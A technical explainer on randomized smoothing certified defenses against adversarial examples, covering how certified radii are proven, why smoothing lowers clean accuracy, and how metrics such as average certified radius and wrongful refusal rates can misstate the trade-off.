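# Why smoothing-based certified defenses lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and how the loss is measured

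## How random noise produces a guarantee

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, against small malicious changes to its input. The defended system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each copy or hides a random part of it, classifies every copy, and returns the most common class. The size of the majority lets one prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. However, the defended system usually makes more mistakes on ordinary, untampered inputs than a comparable model without the defense. It is hard to see why without knowing how the proof works.

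Researchers call maliciously altered inputs adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines one as an input that lies within a small distance of an original but gets a different answer from the model. Its examples are a photograph of a panda, which a network takes for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see, and a stop sign with a few stickers, which people still recognise but networks may not. The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. For the panda, a natural measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, because the changes are tiny and spread over the whole image. For the stickers, it makes more sense to count the changed pixels, however much each one changed.

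Designers evaluate many defenses by running known attacks against a model and reporting how accurate it remains. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call these defenses "best effort" and note that later attacks broke most of them, sometimes within months. A certified defense provides a certificate, which is a proof that no attack can change the model's answer unless it alters the input by more than a given amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as "rigorous but often conservative", meaning that they often guarantee less robustness than the model has.

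*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives some idea of how much a certificate can understate robustness. Robustness under attack exceeded the certified figure in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious statistical bound from only 200 noised copies per input, but that can explain only part of it. The tested figure excluded inputs that the detector already got wrong without any attack, while the certified figure counted them as failures. The attacks were also generated using a different model, which probably made them weaker than attacks aimed at the defended one.

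### Gaussian smoothing, step by step

The standard form of the method comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It starts with a base classifier, an ordinary model that maps each input to one class, and uses it to build a smoothed classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x. Each coordinate of the input (for an image, each colour value of each pixel) receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, which is the same for all inputs.

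Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noised copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a much larger fresh batch (100,000 copies) and count the candidate's votes. Votes from the small batch would flatter the candidate, since they are the reason for choosing it.
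3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the base classifier returns the leading class on a noised copy. The tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. With an error rate α of 0.001, the bound lies above the true p_A in at most one run in a thousand.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, that is, refuse to answer.

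The certified radius comes from a theorem. If the leading class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The procedure above uses this two-class form even with many classes, by treating all the other classes as one.

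The proof is a worst-case argument. When an attacker moves the input, the whole cloud of noised copies moves with it. The defender knows only p_A, the share of the original cloud that the base classifier assigns to the leading class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, a move reduces that share most when the base classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, with the leading class on the side the cloud is leaving. The boundary then starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and a move of length r shortens that distance by r/σ standard deviations, so the leading class keeps its majority until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other base classifier with the same p_A, the leading class keeps at least as large a share after the same move.

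The proof uses only the base classifier's vote shares, so smoothing works with any classifier unmodified, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. A classifier with the worst-case flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Real networks are seldom the worst case, though, and their smoothed versions may withstand larger changes than the certificate covers.

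Lecuyer and colleagues had already derived a guarantee of this kind by a different method, borrowing from differential privacy, a formalism for computing on databases so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the output. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, added calibrated noise near the start of the network, and showed that a small change to the image can then move each class's average score only by a bounded amount. A prediction is certified if the top class's lowest possible score still exceeds every other class's highest. They too averaged over repeated noise draws with confidence bounds, and found that about 300 draws were typically enough to certify a prediction.

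Their bound was looser. For σ = 0.5 and two classes with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, the earlier formula, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, gives a radius of about 0.20, while the newer theorem gives 0.64. The newer proof doesn't change the predictions if the model and noise stay the same, but it still matters for accuracy because it lets a defender certify a given radius with less noise.

### What the radius costs

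The figure of 0.64 is 0.5 × 1.28. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of that size could shift a single value by 0.64, or a hundred values by 0.064 each. In practice the defender doesn't know p_A and bounds it from a vote count. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies go to the leading class, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. If only 100 copies are used and 90 go to that class, the bound falls to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at this noise level, though the true radius may be infinite.

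Doubling the noise to σ = 1.0 would double the radius to 1.28 if p_A stayed at 0.90. But the added noise also makes the base classifier less accurate, which lowers p_A. If p_A falls to about 0.74, the radius is still 0.64, and if p_A falls further, the radius shrinks.

An input whose correct class has a large majority can keep that majority after such a fall. One whose correct class held 55% of the votes at the lower noise level may lose it, and the smoothed classifier may then get the input wrong even without an attack. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on untampered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. Six years later, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still described the trade-off between certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a correct answer and a large enough certified radius) and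 the radius as fundamental.

Some refusals to certify result from how the radius is calculated, not from the noise. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare the two forms of the radius and note that the two-class form, which lumps all the other classes together, is useless when p_A is one half or less. Suppose the leading class has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 20%, and many small classes share the rest. The two-class form abstains, while the full formula would give a radius of about 0.36σ. But the full formula requires bounds that hold for all classes at once. The usual correction divides α by the number of classes, which for ImageNet turns an error rate of one in a thousand into one in a million per class and loosens every bound. Delattre and colleagues reduce this effect by grouping the unlikely classes. In the experiments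 of Cohen and colleagues, the votes that missed the leading class mostly went to one runner-up, so lumping made little difference. It matters more at high noise levels, where votes scatter.

A defender who wants only an answer, without a radius, needs far fewer copies. In a simpler test, the system compares the top two vote counts and abstains when the gap could be due to chance. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies each, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong, so they reduced accuracy little. An attacker can exploit the test by making a change just inside the certified radius, which can narrow the lead until the system abstains but cannot make another class win.

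### Hiding words or pixels instead

Gaussian noise suits changes that are sensibly measured in ℓ2. It suits stickers poorly and text even worse, since 0.5 cannot be added to a word. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses masking instead of added noise. Each copy of the image keeps a small random selection of pixels, and a special "no information" value, distinct from any colour, replaces the rest. The base classifier labels each copy from its visible pixels, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

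Suppose an attacker has altered a few pixels. A copy that shows none of them is identical whether it comes from the original or the tampered image, so the base classifier votes the same way on it. Only copies that show at least one altered pixel can receive a different vote. If the majority is too large for those copies to overturn, the answer is safe. The certificate is therefore a number of pixels, and it holds however much the attacker changes each one. Levine and Feizi used Cohen and colleagues' sampling, confidence bounds and abstention rule unchanged.

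Their demonstration used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and each copy kept 45 of them, so any one pixel appeared in about one copy out of 17. The smoothed classifier still got about 97% of the test digits right, and the median certificate covered 8 altered pixels. When each copy kept only 5 pixels, accuracy was about 32%.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies the idea to the words of documents that a search system ranks. The rationale is that random masking will probably hide some of the tampered words, and that the few left visible will usually not be enough to mislead the model. Levine and Feizi's proof does not rely on the second point, because it assumes that even one visible altered pixel is enough to mislead the model on that copy.

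### Three ways to lose a correct answer

When an undefended model classifies an untampered input correctly but the smoothed classifier does not, the error has at least three possible causes, which require different remedies.

The base classifier may handle noised inputs badly. The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 moves it an ℓ2 distance of roughly 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues observe that the distributions of noised and natural photographs hardly overlap, so a network trained only on clean photographs will not necessarily learn to recognise noised ones. They therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same noise as at test time, following Lecuyer and colleagues, who found that leaving the noise out of training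 brought certified accuracy close to zero. Better training, or a step that cleans up the copies before classification, could in principle remove these errors.

The noise may also have destroyed the information that distinguishes the classes. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at two resolutions with the same noise. The bird is easy to make out at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56. The larger picture repeats its content over neighbouring pixels, and averaging a block of four halves the noise, so each doubling of the resolution lets a classifier tolerate twice the noise level. Without this redundancy, inputs from different classes produce nearly the same noised copies, and no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell them apart. Masking all but five pixels of a digit can also remove the information needed to classify it.

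The vote can also move the boundary between classes. The smoothed classifier's answer at a point depends on the base classifier's answers all around it, so the surrounding class can outvote one that occupies a thin region, even at the region's centre. Cohen and colleagues prove that the boundary can move but does not always do so. If a flat boundary separates two classes, the base and smoothed classifiers agree everywhere, at any noise level. But suppose the inputs lie on a line, with one class between −t and t and the other outside, and the base classifier labels every point correctly. At σ = 1, if t is below about 0.67, fewer than half the noised copies of even the central point land inside the interval, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the inner class.

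This fault differs from lost information because a different base classifier could repair it. Suppose the true interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A base classifier that uses a wider interval, from about −0.76 to 0.76, produces the correct boundaries after the vote, although by itself it would misclassify every clean point between 0.5 and 0.76.

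## What is measured, and what each measure leaves out

All three kinds of error lower accuracy on untampered inputs, but the reported size of the loss depends on what one counts and which model one compares with. An invented test set of 1,000 inputs shows how much. Suppose a smoothed classifier runs at σ = 0.5, and certification with 100,000 noised copies per input gives these results:

| Result on the untampered input | Inputs | Certified radius |
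|---|---|---|
| Correct, p_A about 0.999 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Correct, p_A about 0.945 | 250 | 0.8 |
| Correct, p_A about 0.73 | 230 | 0.3 |
| Correct class leads, but with no provable majority | 20 | none (abstains) |
| Wrong class leads | 300 | counts as zero |

Some of the 300 wrong answers may also have certificates, because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be very stable.

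### Four numbers from one table

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right. If the correct class leads the vote on 700 of 1,000 inputs, clean accuracy is 70%.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs with a correct answer and a certified radius of at least r. For the invented classifier, it is 45% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1.0. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) splits the shortfall from 100% into classification error, where the answer is wrong, and robustness error, where the answer is right but the radius is too small. At r = 0.5, the invented classifier's 55-point shortfall consists of 30 points of classification error and 25 of robustness error. Only the classification error affects a user who never meets an attacker, so certified accuracy at a positive radius is a poor guide to how much clean accuracy is lost.

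Certified accuracy at radius zero can be lower than clean accuracy because it counts abstentions as errors, although Cohen and colleagues treat the two as the same. The invented classifier therefore scores 68% at radius zero, not 70%. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report 67% at radius zero. Their prediction procedure, which takes less computation and requires only a clear lead, got 69% right with 10,000 copies and 65% with 100. Inputs whose correct class leads without a majority may explain the gap between 67% and 69%, if both runs used the same images. The published tables discussed below give the radius-zero figure as clean accuracy.

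Average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong answers and abstentions counted as zero. Here it is (200 × 1.5 + 250 × 0.8 + 230 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.569. It also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is 0.68 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.569. This average does not determine clean accuracy. A classifier that got 380 inputs right, each with a radius of 1.5, and the other 620 wrong would score 0.570 with a clean accuracy of 38%.

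### Which undefended model to compare with

The loss in clean accuracy is undefended accuracy minus clean accuracy, so it depends on which undefended model is chosen. Suppose the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy on the invented test set is 70%. If the same network, trained on ordinary inputs and run once per input, gets 93% right, the loss is 23 points. If the comparison is instead with the base classifier, which was trained on noised inputs and gets 80% right on clean inputs, the loss is only 10 points. Compared with a larger undefended model that gets 98% right, it is 28 points.

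The comparison with the base classifier is the most misleading of these, because training on noise may already have made that classifier less accurate on clean inputs. The comparison leaves out any such loss and measures only the effect of the noise and the vote after training. The measured loss can even be negative, as it would be for the earlier base classifier with the widened interval.

Comparing a smoothed network with the same network undefended isolates the effect of smoothing, and this report defines the accuracy loss by that comparison. A larger undefended model is a relevant baseline for someone deciding how to use their computation. Anyone able to run a network on 100 noised copies of every input could instead run a much bigger network without a defense, and may want to know how much accuracy they would lose in total by choosing smoothing.

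Real figures for ImageNet show the same spread. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) cites an earlier measurement of 75.8% accuracy for an undefended ResNet-50, the type of network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed. Subtracting Cohen and colleagues' radius-zero accuracies from 75.8% gives a drop of about 9 points at σ = 0.25, 19 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 1.0. These figures are rough because Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 images, so the margin of error is about four points either way at 95% confidence.

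*Dual Randomized Smoothing* lists 74.4% at σ = 0.5 for a more recent smoothed classifier, 1.4 points below the ResNet-50 baseline of 75.8%. This gap mixes a loss from noise with a gain from much larger models, because the newer system combines a 305-million-parameter classifier with a 552-million-parameter denoiser, which removes noise before classification. A fair baseline would be the same large classifier's accuracy on clean images, which is presumably well above 75.8%.

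### Average certified radius and the constant classifier

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon average certified radius. They surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based that claim on average certified radius without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

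Their theorem concerns a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class:

1. With K classes, that answer is correct for at least 1/K of the test inputs.
2. On those inputs, all N noised copies vote for the correct class. The lower bound on p_A after N unanimous votes is α^(1/N).
3. Each of those inputs therefore has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), and the average over the test set is at least 1/K times that.
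4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit. To push the average above any target M, it is enough to take N larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

The certificates are all valid, since a constant answer really cannot change. They are just useless to anyone who wants inputs classified.

However, the constant classifier's average radius grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, it would need about 10²⁴ copies per input to average a radius of 1. The usual 100,000 copies limit the radius to about 3.8σ, so the constant classifier would average 0.38, less than any trained classifier that Sun and colleagues tested at that noise level. The theorem alone therefore does not discredit published rankings.

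Their toy example needs far fewer copies. It has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier is constant, and so is right on half of the inputs. The other has a p_A of 0.9 on every input and is always right after the vote. Their average certified radii depend on the number of copies:

| Copies per input | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
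| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses at 100 copies and reverses back at 200. Beyond that the constant classifier stays ahead, although almost anyone would choose the other, which is always right. The constant classifier's average radius reaches about 1.9 at 100,000 copies, while the other's can never exceed 1.28, the radius for a known p_A of 0.9.

### How the number of copies changes the scores

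The sampling budget also affects certified accuracy because it limits the radius that can be certified. Beyond that limit, certified accuracy is zero however good the classifier is. With 100,000 noisy copies of each input, the limit rises from 0.95 at σ = 0.25 to 3.8 at σ = 1.0.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses 10,000 copies, which lowers the maximum certifiable radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Its table therefore shows 0% at radius 1.75 for a classifier at that noise level. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 copies and certified 4.8% of images at the same radius and noise level, with a plainly trained and much smaller model. Judged by these two entries alone, the smaller model would seem more robust. Similarly, both papers report zeros at radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25, but this doesn't prove that no image is that robust, because the radius equals 4σ and certifying it takes a little over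 200,000 unanimous votes.

In the invented test set, cutting the number of noisy copies per input from 100,000 to 100 would lower the maximum certified radius to 0.75. Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 would fall from 20% to zero, and the 200 easiest inputs would contribute at most 0.15 to the average radius instead of 0.30. The base classifier and the noise would not change, and clean accuracy would change little.

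### Gains on easy inputs

A more practical objection to average certified radius is that it gives far more weight to easy inputs than to hard ones. The radius grows with p_A at a rate of σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. This rate is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Sun and colleagues point out that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, although only the second change corrects a wrong answer.

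Suppose a new training method raises the certified radius of the 200 easiest inputs in the invented test set from 1.5 to 1.9, but the model no longer correctly classifies 80 of the 230 inputs that had a radius of 0.3. The average certified radius rises from 0.569 to 0.625, while clean accuracy falls from 70% to 62%.

Sun and colleagues find this pattern on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their comparison starts from plain Gaussian training, the noise training that Cohen and colleagues used. MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, adds a penalty when a correctly classified image has too small a certified radius. CAT-RS, from Jeong and colleagues, looks for especially damaging noise around images that the model already classifies reliably under noise, and ignores some of the hardest noised copies of the others. All figures except the last column are percentages:

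| σ | Training | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.75 | At 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.486 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 34.0 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 44.6 | 27.1 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 29.4 | 13.1 | 0.534 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 39.5 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 0.815 |

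Average radius alone doesn't show how a method affects clean accuracy. At σ = 1.0, MACER's average radius is 42% larger than that of Gaussian training, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 and Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 have the same average radius, 0.562, but their clean accuracies differ by almost eight points. The newer methods certify many more images at large radii, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge as real progress.

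To show how easy it is to raise the average radius, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. Partway through training, it discards every image whose p_A is below 0.4 or 0.5. It then shows the model the easiest remaining images more often and searches for noise that still fools the model on them. At σ = 1.0, it kept only 58% of the training images and reached an average radius of 0.844, the highest in the comparison, with a clean accuracy of 42.0%. At σ = 0.25, its average radius of 0.564 is also nominally the highest, but three repeat runs averaged 0.561, which is level with CAT-RS.

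Two of the paper's results complicate the claim that a higher average radius comes at the expense of hard inputs. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both have a clean accuracy of 43.6%, and CAT-RS has the higher certified accuracy at every positive radius listed. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, discarding hard images and favouring easy ones, without the search for damaging noise, raised the average radius from 0.486 to 0.523 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came when the search was added. A rise in average radius therefore doesn't indicate whether clean accuracy changed, or by how much.

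The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Jeong and colleagues and the later comparison by Sun and colleagues both report 76.3% for CAT-RS, but for Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, Jeong and colleagues report 76.6% and Sun and colleagues report 81.3%. CAT-RS is therefore either 0.3 or 5.0 points less accurate than Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues used four noised versions of each image in Gaussian training, which probably explains much of the difference.

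The baseline also varies within the later paper. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training scores 68.7% in the main comparison, but the baseline in the test of individual training steps is 65.7%. Discarding hard images scores 68.4%, which is a gain of 2.7 points over the weaker baseline but a loss of 0.3 points against the stronger one.

### Two proposed replacements

Sun and colleagues propose measuring p_A with many noisy copies of each test input and reporting its distribution. For every threshold p from 0.5 to 1, the distribution gives the share of test inputs on which the base classifier returns the correct class with probability at least p. The share at 0.5 is essentially the certified accuracy at radius zero, so the distribution also shows accuracy on ordinary inputs.

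A reader can also convert the curve to a different number of samples without running the model again. Suppose a defender uses σ = 1.0, 100 copies and an error rate of 0.01, and wants a radius of 0.5. The confidence bound then requires a p_A of about 0.81. For the training method that neglects hard images, 31.6% of test inputs reach that level, which is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the same model certifies 36.5% of inputs at this radius.

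The conversion works for different certificates as well. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) follows the usual evaluation but calculates the radius as

R = √(−2σ² ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, this formula gives a radius of about 0.51, while the standard formula gives 0.64. Such an input would count towards certified accuracy at r = 0.6 only under the standard formula, even though the model, noise and votes are the same. The p_A curve avoids this problem because it does not depend on the radius formula.

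The curve often cannot rank two models, because one is better than the other only if its share is at least as high at every threshold. At all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training is best for thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.65, and other methods do better at higher thresholds. An average over thresholds would hide this real disagreement. Curves at different noise levels are not comparable, because a p_A of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0. The curve also leaves out the undefended model, so it shows clean accuracy but not how much accuracy was lost to the defense.

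For a fixed sampling budget, Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to train models at several noise levels (σ) and report the best certified accuracy that any of them achieves at each radius. This removes the arbitrary choice of σ from comparisons between training methods. But it hides the loss of clean accuracy, since a deployed model that uses one σ for all inputs cannot switch to the best value for each radius.

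A curve that combines the best accuracy at each radius across noise levels can hide a loss of clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports for an existing denoiser-based classifier, the best accuracy is 86.6% at radius zero, with σ = 0.25, and 28.6% at radius 1.0, with σ = 0.5. Neither model achieves both. The model at σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at radius 1.0, and the model at σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 73.5%, about 13 points lower than the combined curve shows.

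Sun and colleagues intend their proposal for someone who fixes the radius first and then builds the best model for it. If an application has to withstand changes of size 1.0, its designer doesn't care how a model at σ = 0.25 would do, so the best-over-σ figure seems the right basis for choosing a training method. The designer will still want to know how often the chosen model fails on ordinary inputs, which one more column would show. Cohen and colleagues included that column in 2019. Their ImageNet summary gives the best σ for each radius, along with that model's certified and clean accuracy. At radius 3.0, the best σ is 1.0, with 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy.

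### Losses in language models

A language model that generates text has no single clean accuracy, because most requests have many acceptable answers. Evaluators instead measure benign utility, the model's performance on harmless tasks while the defense is running. Benign utility includes multiple-choice scores, instruction following and wrongful refusals, but a defense can worsen any one of these while barely affecting the others.

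Multiple-choice tests measure whether the model can still find the right answer among a few options. They suit smoothing because the system can take a vote over the option letters just as it would over image classes. But some correct answers come from guessing. With four options, chance alone gives 25%, so a fall from 70% to 55% removes a third of the model's 45-point advantage over chance. The tests are also a poor measure of writing, since a model could pick the correct letter from a partly masked question and be unable to write a coherent paragraph about the same subject.

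Instruction-following tests check whether a response meets explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a ban on certain words. A requirement can depend on a single word, so masking "not" or "three" may spoil the response even when the topic is still obvious. Free-text responses to different noised copies will also rarely match word for word, so there is usually no majority response. The designer has to pick one response, combine several, or restrict the vote to a simpler matter, such as whether to answer at all. Each choice can lower the quality of the text in ways a multiple-choice test would not detect.

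The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended model declines. It matters most for defenses that vote on whether a request is harmful and then pass the unmasked request to the model. Exam questions seldom look dangerous, so such a defense may leave multiple-choice scores unchanged while it blocks people who ask how to kill a frozen computer process. Test prompts therefore need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a model that responds to every request with nonsense would have a wrongful refusal rate of zero.

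Refusals raise the same counting problem as abstentions. Suppose a defended model refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless questions and answers 720 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 80% if the evaluator excludes the refusals and 72% if they count as failures. A model that refuses every request would be perfectly safe from prompts designed to extract harmful text, just as a constant classifier is perfectly robust.

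### What a report of the trade-off must state

- The clean accuracy of the defended model and its abstention or refusal rate, with a note on whether abstentions count as errors.
- The accuracy of the same network without the defense, on the same test inputs. If the defended system includes larger models than the baseline, the report should give the undefended accuracy of those too.
- The noise level or retained fraction, with clean accuracy and certified accuracy from one and the same model.
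- Certified accuracy at several radii or the distribution of p_A, in addition to any average.
- The number of noised copies, the error rate α and the formula for the radius.
- The number of test inputs, and the spread between repeated training runs if the differences are small.
- For language models, separate scores for multiple-choice questions, instruction following and wrongful refusals, each next to the undefended model's score.

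## What the proofs show about Gaussian noise

When a smoothed classifier is 20 points less accurate than an undefended one, the gap alone doesn't show whether the training, the noise or the vote caused it. Proofs can separate these causes because their authors choose the base classifier and can calculate exactly how the vote affects it. But the class regions and data sets in the proofs are far simpler than those of real photographs, and some of the assumptions don't hold for networks in use.

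### From a flat boundary to a vanishing class

Voting does not reduce accuracy when two classes meet at a flat boundary. If an input is at distance D from the boundary, its original class gets a share Φ(D/σ) of the votes, where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. This share is always more than half. Cohen and colleagues show that the certificate is also exact here, with a certified radius equal to D. If D is 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers the majority from 98% to 69%, but the radius stays at 0.5. The system only needs more copies to establish the smaller majority.

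So if the base classifier gets a clean input right and the vote gets it wrong, the cause must be the shape of the class regions. The simplest harmful shape is an interval on a line, where an inner class between −a and a disappears once σ exceeds about 1.48a. As σ increases toward that value, the region shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. At σ = a, the smoothed classifier assigns the inner class to every point between −0.93a and 0.93a. At σ = 1.4a, the limits are ±0.48a, and increasing σ by another 6% removes the class.

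In many dimensions, much less noise is enough to make a class region disappear. Suppose the class fills a ball of radius R. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares, one per coordinate, each averaging σ², so when d is large the length is close to σ√d. Once σ√d exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the central input land outside the ball. With two classes, the ball disappears at σ = 1.48R in one dimension, 0.65R in three, 0.14R in 50 and 0.018R in 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The change is abrupt in 3,072 dimensions, where nearly all copies of the central input stay inside the ball when σ is 5% below the critical value, but only about one in 10,000 does when σ is 5% above it.

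### Bounded regions and cones

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, extend this to bounded regions of any shape. Enlarging a class region can only add to its votes, so if the smallest ball that contains a region would disappear, the region itself must disappear too. With c classes, a class needs at least 1/c of the votes to win. From this they derive two conditions, with R now the radius of the smallest enclosing ball:

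- The region shrinks if σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)).
- The region disappears if σ > R√c / √d.

Both formulas give upper bounds, and the real thresholds are lower. For two classes in 50 dimensions, the second formula gives 0.20R, while the paper's own numerical calculation gives 0.14R. For ten classes in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 0.057R, but a ball already receives less than a tenth of the votes at about 0.018R.

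Mohapatra and colleagues then apply the result to images. If colour values run from 0 to 1, every possible image lies within a distance of √d/2 from mid-grey. Putting that radius into the second formula with c = 2, the case for certificates that need an outright majority, gives σ = 0.707 at any resolution. They conclude that a class whose region lies within that distance of mid-grey cannot be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, a range that includes noise levels people use.

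The arithmetic is right, but networks trained on noise don't meet the condition. At σ = 1.0, practically every noised copy of an image lies outside the ball, because many of the copy's colour values are below 0 or above 1. Training on such copies extends the class regions to where the copies are. Without this extension, Cohen and colleagues could not have certified 12% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0.

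The second family of theorems covers regions that extend to infinity but fit inside a cone. Near the tip, where the cone is narrow, the noise pushes copies of an input out through the sides, so the tip of the smoothed region moves inward. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that this happens at high enough σ whenever the angle between the cone's axis and its side is below a limit. The limit is 76.7° for the dimensions and class count of MNIST, 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet. With only two classes, it is 90°.

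The tip's retreat is proportional to σ. At distance t from the tip, a cone with angle θ has a radius of t·tan θ, and the sideways noise has a length of about σ√(d − 1). The tip retreats by roughly the distance at which these are equal, t = σ√(d − 1)/tan θ. For a 45° cone in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 55σ (the proven minimum is about 20σ). Even an 85° cone, which is nearly a half-space, retreats by almost 5σ. Certified radii also fall short of the true distance to the boundary. For a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions, the largest radius obtainable at any noise level was 84% of that distance for an 80° cone, but only 49% for a 10° cone.

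These large numbers depend on the region being narrow in all directions at once. Suppose a class depends on only two features, and its region lies between two flat boundaries that meet at a right angle and extends without limit in every other direction. The corner then retreats by only 0.77σ, whether the input has two coordinates or 3,072. No cone narrower than a half-space contains this region, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The size of the retreat depends on how many directions confine a class, which Mohapatra and colleagues don't measure for any trained network.

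### Unequal losses across classes

If smoothing shrinks narrow class regions most, some classes should lose far more accuracy than others. Mohapatra and colleagues found this inequality in networks trained with noise and then in networks trained without it. Before smoothing, the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise had accuracies ranging from 78% on its worst class to 96% on its best. Smoothing at σ = 0.12 widened the range to 0% to 100%. At σ = 0.5, one class scored 98% and more than three quarters of the classes scored zero, so the network was evidently giving almost every noised image the same label. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25.

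Training on noise helped a great deal, but the classes remained unequal. These are the CIFAR-10 averages when training and voting use the same noise level:

| σ | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 |
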